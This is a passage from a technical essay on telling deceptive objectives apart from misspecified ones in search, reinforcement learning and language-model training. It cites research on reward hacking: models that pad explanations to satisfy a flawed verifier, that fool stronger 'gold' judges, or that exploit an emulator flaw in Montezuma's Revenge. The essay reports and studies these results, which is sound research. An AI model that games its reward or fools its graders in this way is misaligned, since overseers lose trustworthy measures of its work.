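Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for a bias toward short translations. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that MAP decoding, the search for the single most probable output, can return a bad output even when the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. An accurate model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text ε/10. Each bad text is then more probable than any good abstract unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, each good one is more probable than any bad text until ε reaches one third.

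Longer sentences have more good translations, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the empty translation scored highest for almost all sentences of more than 40 word pieces. It also explains how the most probable output can still be rare. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from their models. On every test set, at least two thirds of the sentences had no empty translations among the 1,000, and the rest had about one each.

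On this account, the mistake is treating the probability of a single output as a measure of its quality. The robot arm in Metaworld had the opposite problem, since the measure was sound but the predictions fed into it were wrong.

If the trouble comes from spreading probability over many good answers, it should disappear when there is only one good answer. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact search on models that inflect words, such as turning the German *Bruder* ("brother") into its genitive plural, *Brüder*. Across 90 languages, the empty string never scored highest under a Transformer, the type of network that Stahlberg and Byrne had used. Under a second type of model, it scored highest for 2% of words on average. Exact search did not lower the Transformer's accuracy, which was 90.34% with greedy search and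 90.37% with exact search.

The second model did much worse in Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples, where the empty string scored highest for 81% of words. Forster and colleagues therefore leave open whether the problem in translation comes from having many right answers or from having too little training data for such a large space of outputs.

#### Newer language models

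General-purpose language models have the same fault to varying degrees. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, released in 2023, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, as we would expect if empty responses win when probability is split among many good answers.

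In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on six benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and medical questions. They compared eight methods of generating answers, none of which was an exact search. Changing a method's settings to favor probable answers almost always produced more probable ones, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

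On most of the benchmarks, a model was more often correct on the questions where it gave its answer a high probability. But a search chooses among answers to the same question, and among those Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness. A modest search can still help in translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that beam search with five candidates gave consistently better translations than random sampling from the same language models.

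### More capable agents and lower true reward

Exact search is rarely possible in reinforcement learning, so researchers strengthen the learner gradually. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, and trained agents on them. They also defined a true reward for each setting, but used it only to evaluate the agents.

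They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In individual settings they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases it dropped sharply at a certain size because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

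One such switch happened where a ramp joins a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged the cars they controlled, which slowed the traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped those cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake. But the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

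Anyone who tested only the small networks would have had no warning. The result also depends on which capability the researchers increase. In Riverraid, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying did no harm as the networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Most of the proxies had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, including some that ended up lowering it, so a proxy with a good overall correlation can still fail under a strong search.

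The results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes setting, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a patient with little money and used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. A patient with good insurance might call it a success.

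### Sampling and training against an imperfect reward

The simplest way to search harder with a language model is *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes N answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Adding answers can raise the top score but never lower it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) increased N to 512 on three sets of problems with known answers, so they could check whether the chosen answers were right.

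| Problems | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

With more answers to choose from, the system increasingly picked unusual ones that the reward model overrated. When Yu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for unusual answers from the score, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.1%, close to its peak of 82.6%. The sampling had not changed, so the earlier decline came from the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rise and fall in true reward as inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods, including best-of-N.

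Where quality stops rising depends partly on how much data the reward model learned from. Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model of this process, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

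M is the number of comparisons, and K limits how far optimization may move the language model from its starting behavior, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the bound. More comparisons raise it only slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand to a million raises it by about 38%. Experiments in which a large reward model replaced the human judges fitted this pattern closely. A plateau in quality may therefore mean that the reward model was trained on too few comparisons, even if the judges were asked the right question.

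#### Experiments with a control

Falling quality could also be a side effect of heavy training. To rule that out, researchers need to apply the same amount of training to a sound objective. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) does this on a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. A program allows or blocks an action according to fixed rules, and a language model explains the decision by citing the facts that mattered. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so another program can work out which facts really mattered.

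The model's explanations scored 0.731 before this training. After 150 steps on the exact reward, they averaged 0.871 over two runs. The same number of steps on a flawed reward, which checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, brought that reward to 0.940 but lowered the true score to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing eight facts where three were enough. In ten replications with other models and settings, the flawed reward always did worse than the exact one, clearly in seven, but the size of the damage varied.

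In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) found that the same objective was sound for one purpose and misspecified for another. Language models proposed genetic circuits, a simulator that used little compute scored them, and the models revised their proposals. Flynn then judged the same chosen circuits by two more detailed measures, the burden on the cell's growth and the separation between the circuit's "on" and "off" signals. *Regret* is how far the chosen circuit falls short of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one family of circuits, the simulator's top choice was also the best for signal separation but had a regret of 0.771 for growth. As the search became more intensive, regret for growth rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while regret for separation fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

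Across Flynn's experiments, regret rose with more search only when the language model saw the simulator's scores and could revise its designs. When the models just produced more designs and the simulator picked the best, regret fell for one model and hardly changed for another. But regret started near 0.9 for both models, so it had little room to rise.

### Results that are easy to misread

**An unchanged result is weak evidence of either fault.** More of the same search may never escape a deceptive objective. The hill climber at 00000 can run for a year and still be there, as it would be if the objective were misspecified. Fresh random starts soon solve a single trap, since 6 of the 32 possible starts lead to 11111. But if ten traps are chained into a 50-bit string, all ten blocks must begin at one of those 6 starts, and the chance of that is about 1 in 19 million. Robots in Lehman and Stanley's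 maze experiments stayed stuck in a similar way, and when Jia and colleagues quadrupled the search on PushT, most of the search failures remained.

A misspecified objective can also leave quality almost unchanged. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a reward that checked only the model's stated decision, not its reasons. Nearly every answer soon earned full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714.

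**Quality can fall under a deceptive objective too.** Suppose the designers of the five-bit trap measure quality by the number of ones. A climb from 01101 to 00000 raises J from 1 to 4 while quality falls from three ones to none. The objective is deceptive rather than misspecified, because 11111 still has the highest score. A fall in quality means that the objective misranks the old and new results, but a stronger search might find something better than both. Stahlberg and Byrne could rule this out because exact search finds the highest-scoring result, and Flynn could by scoring all 21,362 combinations of parts in the study. With sampling or ordinary training, the designers have to look at what the search found and judge whether anything they want could score higher.

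**Quality can rise under a misspecified objective.** *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics with a reward for correct formatting alone. The model formatted 97% of its answers correctly, earning nearly the maximum reward. Its accuracy also rose, but in two runs the gain was only 30% and 16% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Without that comparison, the rise in accuracy would have made the formatting reward look sound.

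Imperfect rewards are often good enough in practice. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using other language models as graders. Training with one inexpensive grader produced, on average, 95% of the improvement produced by training with the best grader they tested. Very weak graders could do harm, but the outcome also depended on the model being trained. On hard medical questions, the same weak grader left a model with 1.7 billion parameters well below its starting level, while a model with 8 billion still improved. Rising quality at one level of capability therefore doesn't show that the objective is sound at another.

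### A separate measure of quality

This test works only if the designers can measure quality without using the stated score. In translation, they could compare outputs with human reference texts, and in mathematics they can check them against known answers. For open-ended writing, they usually have a stronger language model judge the outputs, and the diagnosis can depend on what they ask it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained a model to answer medical questions. A weak grader checked each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubric to the same answers, but only for evaluation. The weak grader's scores climbed throughout training, while the panel's leveled off. Of the criteria the weak grader newly marked as met, the share rejected by all three panel models grew from 39%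 to 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

With a better grader, the two sets of scores rose together and HealthBench results kept improving, so the reward appeared sound. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked strong judges which answers were better overall, without showing them the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that on 78.4% of prompts the judges preferred the model from before the training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric gave too little weight to those losses. The panel could not detect this because it used the same rubric.

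A judge with its own criteria can still share the weaknesses of the grader used in training. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models trained with a reasoning model as grader also fooled the stronger "gold" judge meant to catch them. The models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Scores from both the grader and the judge rose, as they would have under a sound objective.

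## Testing whether the objective points toward the intended solution

When the reference solution outscores the one the search returned, the designers know that the search failed, but not why. The search may have stopped too early, or it may be unable to produce the intended solution at all, like the planner in Metaworld whose plans were too short to reach the goal. The objective may also be flat or deceptive. The cause matters because more computing time helps a search that stopped too early but may do nothing if the objective is deceptive.

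A flat objective is easy to mistake for a deceptive one. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested several searches on a "Royal Road" function, which divides a string of 64 bits into eight equal blocks and gives eight points for each block of all ones. Changing a zero to a one never lowers the score, so nothing leads the search away from the best string. But a block with seven ones earns no more than a block with none. Two hill climbers that moved only to higher-scoring strings never found the best string in 256,000 evaluations, while a genetic algorithm found it in an average of 61,334.

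To detect deception itself, researchers either repeat the search without the objective or measure how scores change with distance from the intended solution.

### Repeating the search without the objective

If an objective leads a search away from the goal, the same search should do at least as well without it. Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that has to drive through a maze in a limited time. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more indicate the direction of the goal. A neural network turns the readings into steering and speed. NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, evolves a population of 250 of these networks, starting with small ones and gradually adding neurons and connections.

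The objective was

f = b − d,

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. A robot at the goal has d = 0, the best possible value, so the objective ranks the intended solution highest. Any failure is therefore a search failure. In an empty room, f would guide the robot straight to the goal, but both of the mazes had dead ends that led close to it. In the harder one, evolution had to pass through robots with much lower scores before it could produce one that reached the goal.

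Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with the same settings and changed only how it chose which robots to copy. One version favored robots with a high f. A second, called *novelty search*, favored robots that ended up where few others had. It scored a robot x by

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k,

where μ₁ to μ_k are the k robots that finished nearest to x, and dist is the squared distance between two finishing points. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. A robot that drives into a familiar dead end gets a low ρ, however close to the goal the dead end is. Novelty search used the location of the goal only to know when to stop. The third version was a control that gave every robot a random score.

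Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

| Robots selected by | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

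Novelty search's 39 successes on the hard maze rule out two explanations for the objective's poor result. The networks could guide a robot to the goal, and the budget was large enough, since successful runs needed only 35,109 evaluations on average.

The comparison with random selection is harder to interpret. It shows that the objective gave no useful guidance on the hard maze, but a flat objective would also give none, because scoring every robot equally amounts to choosing at random. A difference of one run in 40 doesn't show that the objective did harm either. The robots' final positions are better evidence of deception. They clustered in the dead ends under the objective but spread evenly through the maze under novelty search. A flat objective would not have drawn them to the dead ends.

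On the medium maze, the same formula was clearly better than random selection, although novelty search was three times as fast. So whether f is deceptive depends on the maze as well as the formula.

Allowing more time did not help much. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) used the distance objective to evolve solvers of the hard maze for a later experiment. They allowed up to 500,000 evaluations per run, twice the original limit, and needed 306 runs to get 50 successes, a rate of 16%.

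The main experiment in "Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration" addressed a common criticism of novelty search, that it is just random or exhaustive search. Robots evolved by novelty search explored significantly more of a larger, unfamiliar maze than robots with random networks did. They had therefore learned general skills, such as avoiding walls, rather than one route. Robots evolved with the distance objective did about as well.

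#### A walking robot

Lehman and Stanley repeated the comparison on a harder problem, a simulated two-legged robot. It had six movable joint axes, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. The objective was the squared distance it traveled in 15 seconds, or before it fell. For novelty search, they described a walk by the robot's position at each second, so falling in a new way scored as well as walking in a new way.

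Over 50 runs, the robots evolved for novelty traveled 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for those evolved for distance. The best novelty robot traveled 13.7 meters and the best distance robot 6.8. The longer walks serve as reference solutions, showing that the search for distance missed walks that score higher on its own objective.

The objective probably did worse because walking requires a repeated swing of the legs, and a robot that begins to swing them usually falls at once and scores badly. It can score better by lunging forward and falling as far away as possible. The gaits fit this explanation. More than 40% of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait. This experiment had no random control, so it shows that the objective was a worse guide than novelty, but not that it was worse than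 no guide.

#### Reading the results together

Suppose a reference solution has already outscored the returned one. The three searches then point to different causes:

| Objective compared with random selection | Scores during the run | Search for novelty | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Still rising at the end | Succeeds or fails | Too little search |
| About the same | Hardly change | Succeeds | Flat objective |
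| About the same or worse | Rise, then stall below the reference's score | Succeeds | Deception |
| About the same | Any pattern | Fails | Undecided |

These are rules of thumb, and real problems can combine causes. The medium maze does not fit any row neatly, because the objective helped there but also slowed the search.

### When novelty search is a poor control

Novelty search can fail for reasons unrelated to the objective, so its failure doesn't show why the original search failed. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into the empty space around it. The route to the goal was still difficult, but a robot could now finish somewhere new without learning to get around walls. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, not a significant difference. Designers who had tried only the open maze might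 have concluded that the robot could not do the task.

Novelty search's success also depends on how behavior is described. It still worked well when Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along the robot's route instead of one, and when they recorded only which square of a coarse grid the robot finished in. In the worst case, a grid of 16 squares, it took about three times as long as with exact positions. But when they described each robot only by its value of f, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of the maze then counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found the right path could fail to count as novel because another had reached a dead end at the same distance.

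This version used exactly the same information as the objective and still beat it, so some of the trouble came from always preferring higher scores. Lehman and Stanley report here that the objective succeeded 4 times out of 40, rather than 3. But novelty search lost most of its advantage when it no longer had the exact finishing points, so part of its success came from better information.

*Fitness Uniform Optimization* (Hutter and Legg, 2006) presents a related method that needs no description of behavior. It picks a random score between the lowest and highest in the population, then copies the candidate whose score is closest, so low-scoring candidates survive alongside high-scoring ones. In the five-bit trap, ordinary selection soon eliminates strings with four ones because they score 0. Hutter and Legg's method would choose them about as often as 00000, and each is only one change away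 from 11111.

Designers can also try more than one control. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) tests a method that predicts where the next generation of robots will finish, based on where the last few generations did, and rewards robots that finish far from the predicted positions. Unlike novelty search, this method can return to places it has already visited. On 60 randomly generated mazes, it found the goal more often and faster on average than novelty search, and both did better than the distance objective.

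None of these controls can detect misspecification. Novelty search does not use J, so it behaves identically on the deceptive and the misspecified five-bit functions. If it describes each string by its number of ones, there are only six behaviors to discover, and 11111 is one of them. If novelty search finds 11111 and a hill climber does not, that is evidence of deception only if 11111 also outscores 00000. The mazes met the equivalent condition because a robot at the goal got the highest possible score. On other problems, the designers have to use the original objective to score what novelty search found.

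### Keeping the best solution of each kind

*Quality-diversity* algorithms make that scoring part of the search. Gravina and colleagues describe them as looking for a population that is as varied as possible and whose members all perform well. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides the possible behaviors into cells, such as the squares of a grid laid over the maze, and stores the highest-scoring solution found in each. At each step it copies a stored solution, changes the copy at random and scores it. The new solution is stored in its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one. Because solutions compete only within a cell, a robot in a dead end can't displace a robot in another part of the maze.

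The resulting archive contains a score for every kind of behavior that the search discovered, including many that the designers had not thought of. On the five-bit functions, with one cell for each number of ones, a complete archive would contain these scores:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive objective | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Misspecified objective | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

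The designers can tell whether the objective is deceptive or misspecified by comparing the scores of the first and last cells. The falling scores between those cells show the deception. The designers can therefore use one archive both to compare scores and to look for deception.

Each entry is only the best score found so far, so a low score for an acceptable behavior may mean the algorithm has not searched that cell enough. The cells also have to separate wanted from unwanted behavior. Suppose the grid records only where a robot finishes, and a bug in the simulator lets some robots pass through walls. A robot that drives around the walls and one that passes through them can finish in the same square. The archive keeps whichever scores higher, so the exploit may replace the solution the designers need for comparison.

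### Measuring whether scores rise toward the solution

If the intended solution is known, the designers can measure the landscape around it without running a search. *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* (Jones and Forrest, 1995) proposed sampling candidates and correlating their scores with their distances from the highest-scoring solution. The idea comes from an older kind of search in artificial intelligence, which uses a rule of thumb to estimate each option's distance from the goal. An ideal fitness function would also indicate this distance, with scores that rise steadily as candidates get closer.

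The *fitness distance correlation* is

r = C / (s_J · s_D),

where C is the covariance of score and distance, and s_J and s_D are their standard deviations. For bit strings, the distance is usually the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The usual thresholds, as Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, sets them out, are:

- If r is above 0.15, scores rise with distance from the best solution, so the problem is misleading.
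- If r is below −0.15, scores rise toward the best solution and the problem should be fairly easy.
- If r is between these values, the number settles nothing, and the next step is to plot scores against distances and look for a pattern.

Jones and Forrest found that the measure correctly classified both deceptive problems that are easy in practice and difficult problems that are not deceptive. In his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, Jones (1995) calls it remarkably reliable on many published test problems, even though the calculation uses no knowledge of how a genetic algorithm works.

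#### The five-bit functions

Both five-bit functions are small enough to calculate r from all 32 strings. For the deceptive version, the scores average 1.69 and the distances to 11111 average 2.5. The covariance is 0.78 and the standard deviations are 1.18 and 1.12, so

r = 0.78 / (1.18 × 1.12) ≈ 0.59.

This is far above 0.15, which correctly marks the trap as misleading. The other values come from the same calculation, done for the misspecified version and for distances to 00000.

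| Objective | Distance measured to 11111 | Distance measured to 00000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (11111 scores 5) | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Misspecified (11111 scores 3.5) | 0.75 | −0.75 |

When distance is measured to 11111, both functions look misleading, and the misspecified one looks worse. Designers who assumed that their intended solution had the highest score would diagnose severe deception and start improving the search. But Jones and Forrest define the measure using distance to the highest-scoring solution, which is 00000 in the misspecified function. With that distance, r is −0.75, which indicates an easy problem. The search found 00000 without trouble, but the objective should have given 11111 the highest score.

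The correlation therefore can't replace the score comparison, because the designers need to know which of the two strings scores higher before they can choose where to measure from.

The difference between 0.59 and 0.75 comes entirely from the score of 11111. Each of the other 31 strings scores exactly one less than its distance from 11111, so without that one string the correlation is exactly 1 for both functions. On larger problems even this difference would disappear, because a random sample of long strings would almost certainly miss the best one.

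A single extreme score can also reverse the result. If 11111 scores 100 instead of 5, r falls to −0.35, which suggests an easy problem, but the hill climber gets stuck as often as before.

#### An easy problem with no correlation

Altenberg built a function with almost no correlation that a genetic algorithm can nevertheless solve. Its score depends on how often a string switches between zeros and ones. Let S be the number of switches in a string of L bits, and h its Hamming distance from the string of all ones, which has the top score of 1. Strings at that distance have 2h(L − h)/L switches on average, and the score is

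J = 1 − S · L / (2h(L − h)),

with 0 in place of any negative result. The string 11110000 has one switch where four would be average, so it scores 0.75.

Flipping every bit of a string leaves its score the same but moves it from near the optimum to far away, or vice versa. These pairs cancel out, so the correlation is zero. Altenberg slightly lowered the score of the all-zero string so that there is only one optimum, but this hardly changes the correlation. His plot of scores against distances showed no useful pattern either. By Jones's rules, a search guided by the score should have done no better than random search.

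The problem turned out to be much easier. With crossover and no mutation, a genetic algorithm found the optimum in all 200 runs on 24-bit strings and in 41% of runs on 50-bit strings. The successful 50-bit runs evaluated about a million strings, roughly a billionth of all possible 50-bit strings. Crossover works well here because it can join long runs of equal bits. For example, cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle and swapping the halves produces 11111111.

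When Altenberg allowed only mutation, the algorithm never found the optimum. It settled on strings that were half zeros and half ones. For eight bits, those strings score 0.75, while strings one bit away from the optimum score at most 0.43. A search that changes one bit at a time would therefore have to pass through lower-scoring strings to reach the optimum, as in the five-bit trap. The objective is deceptive for mutation and easy for crossover, but its correlation is near zero in both cases.

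The measure worked once Altenberg counted distance in moves the search could make. The number of switches is also the smallest number of crossovers needed to reach the optimum, and scores rose clearly as that number fell. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) describes a similar effect in problems built from modules inside larger modules. These problems look misleading when distance counts single bits, but not at the higher levels, where it counts whole modules.

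A suitable distance is often hard to find. Hutter and Legg point out that two candidates with very different codes may do the same thing, for example if most of their bits have no effect. For computer programs, no general procedure can decide whether two candidates behave alike. Altenberg also tested *evolvability*, the chance that offspring score higher than their parents, which doesn't require a distance. It correctly predicted both results, but he had to run the genetic algorithm to measure it, so it saved no work.

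### Whether deception explains why problems are hard

In the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about how far deception could explain why search is difficult. Das and Whitley (1991) stated one side in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Whitley's definition, as Forrest and Mitchell report it, uses blocks like those in the five-bit trap. A problem contains deception if the best-scoring block at some set of positions disagrees with the best-scoring block at a larger set that includes them. If a problem contains no deception, then at every single position the bit with the higher average score is the one in the optimum. The optimum can then be found one position at a time, so the problem doesn't seem challenging.

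The argument depends on the averages being easy to estimate. Take a 50-bit function that scores the string of all ones 1 and every other string 0. At each position, strings with a one score higher on average than strings with a zero, so the function contains no deception. But the difference is only 1/2⁴⁹, which is too small for any practical sample to reveal. Flat objectives can therefore be extremely hard to search without being deceptive in Whitley's sense.

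Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected that the definition uses averages over all possible strings, but a genetic algorithm's population is no longer an even sample of them after the first generation. Suppose strings beginning with 111 score 2, strings beginning with 0 score 1, and all others score 0. Over all strings, those that begin with 0 average 1 and those that begin with 1 average only 0.5, so the first bit is deceptive. If an evenly mixed population reproduces in proportion to its scores, the strings that scored 0 leave no offspring. After one round of selection, before any crossover or mutation, every remaining string that begins with 1 scores 2, so the averages are no longer misleading.

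Forrest and Mitchell added evidence that problems can be hard without misleading blocks. They proved that in the family of functions their genetic algorithm had failed on, every set of positions has at least one top-scoring block that matches the optimum. One researcher's definition of an "easy" problem could be read to include these functions. Forrest and Mitchell also objected to counting only the global optimum as success. Some textbook traps have a second-best solution that scores almost as well, and for many purposes either solution would do.

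Part of the disagreement was over what "deceptive" means. Lehman and Stanley's practical definition is based on running time, which makes every hard problem deceptive. That definition suits an argument about the limits of objectives, but it is too broad for deciding how to fix a search.

### Mapping the peaks

Newer methods describe a landscape in more detail than a single correlation can. GraphFLA, released in 2025, is software for studying how mutations affect DNA, RNA and proteins. It computes 20 features of a landscape, including how rugged it is and how easily a search can climb to its highest points. The *local optima network*, introduced in 2008, draws each local optimum as a point and connects two points if the search can get from one to the other. A 2025 survey, *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, compares ways of drawing such maps and finds that none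 is best for every purpose.

Such a map is most useful for diagnosis if it includes how many starting points lead to each peak. Jones developed "reverse hill climbing" for this, which works backward from a chosen solution to find the starting points from which a climber would reach it. He used the results to predict how long a given climber would take. On the five-bit functions, the counts would be the same for the deceptive and misspecified versions, which differ only in the height of the peak at 11111.

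## Changing the starting point or the reward and running again

Designers can also rerun the search from the solution they wanted and see whether it stays there, or change the reward and see whether the failure goes away. Either experiment is easy to misread, because some outcomes are just as likely under a deceptive objective as under a misspecified one.

### Starting at the intended solution

Suppose a search accepts only changes that raise the score. If it starts at the intended solution and ends at the unwanted one, the unwanted solution must have the higher score, so the objective is misspecified.

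This works only if the search starts exactly at the intended solution. A hill climber that starts at 11100, just two bits away from 11111, ends at 00000 under both five-bit functions.

Many searches also accept worse solutions some of the time. An evolutionary algorithm can lose its best candidate by chance, and a reinforcement learner can lose a skill while practicing another. The designers should therefore compute J at the start and end. If J went up, the new solution is better under the objective. If J went down, the search lost a higher-scoring solution, which is no evidence against the objective.

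A search that stays at the intended solution is harder to interpret. A hill climber that changes one bit at a time stays at 11111 under both five-bit functions. Staying is better evidence for the objective if the search had many ways to leave and plenty of time to try them.

In reinforcement learning, the designers can start from a policy that already imitates a demonstration and then train it on the reward. This is the closest equivalent to starting at 11111, and Jia and colleagues did something similar for planners with warm starts. Or the designers can leave the policy untrained and start each practice run partway through the task, in a situation taken from the demonstration. The agent doesn't have to find its way to that situation, but it still has to learn what to do there.

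### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known use of demonstration states as starting points is in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and diamonds in chambers full of traps. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The chances of getting through each stage multiply, so random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018).

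They recorded one demonstration, about 15 minutes long, that scored 71,500 points. They were novices and needed a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Training began near the end of this recording. Whenever at least 20% of the practice runs matched or beat the demonstration's score for the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point a little earlier. To learn to reach the first key, for example, the agent began one jump away from it, then halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull. By the end of training, it could play from the beginning without help. It learned only from the game's score and did not copy the demonstrator's actions.

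Salimans and Chen also tested the method on a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where one wrong step sends the agent back to the start and only the last step earns a reward. For a walk of N steps, learning time grew roughly as 2^N when the agent began at the usual starting point, but roughly as N² when it began from demonstration states. For 20 steps, 2^N is about a million and N² is 400.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 74,500. The best earlier result in Salimans and Chen's comparison was 41,098, and three of the five earlier methods scored below 7,000. The demonstration, which scored 71,500, already showed that all five had missed higher-scoring solutions. The new starting points helped to show why, and OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), concludes that finding the rewards in this game is harder than learning to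 repeat the actions that earn them. The evidence is imperfect because Salimans and Chen also used a much larger neural network than was usual for Atari games.

#### A key that came back

The agent departed from the demonstrated solution. Salimans and Chen attribute its extra 3,000 points to diamonds that the demonstrator had left behind, and collecting those is better play. More questionably, when a key it had already taken reappeared at 4:25 in the video of its game, the agent used it to continue by a different route.

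In the notes published with their code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the researchers wrote that the agent learned to "exploit a flaw in the emulator", the software that runs the game. In the paper, they called the returning key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". If it is a feature, the agent found a legitimate strategy that its teachers had missed. But the score is misspecified if the key's return is a flaw, the designers would reject a run that depends on it, and such a run beats the best run that doesn't use it. Weaker agents didn't get far enough into the game to reveal this.

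#### When the agent fails from a good start

The same method did not work on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, and some training runs on Montezuma's Revenge also failed. An agent that starts close to a reward and still can't learn to collect it has a problem other than exploration. OpenAI suggests that Gravitar and Pitfall may be harder to see. The researchers themselves had trouble playing them on the agent's low-resolution screen, and larger networks helped somewhat. Pitfall's scoring did not cause the failure, since Go-Explore later beat the average human player with the same score as its objective. A failure from a good starting point therefore does not by itself show that the objective is deceptive or misspecified.

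The method also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, as Irpan (2018) points out in a blog post about Go-Explore. An experimenter can't start a real bicycle in the middle of a turn, for example.

### Why a successful patch proves little

Designers usually respond to a failure by changing the reward. Suppose they replace the five-bit function with a count of ones. The hill climber now reaches 11111 from all 32 starts, whether the original function was deceptive or misspecified, so its success doesn't show which fault the original had. The same is true of famous fixes, such as the one Karl Sims used to stop virtual creatures from covering distance by falling over.

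A more informative patch leaves the scores of the two solutions alone and changes only the scores between them. In this example, the scores now change in equal steps from 00000 to 11111:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive objective, smoothed | 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Misspecified objective, smoothed | 4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

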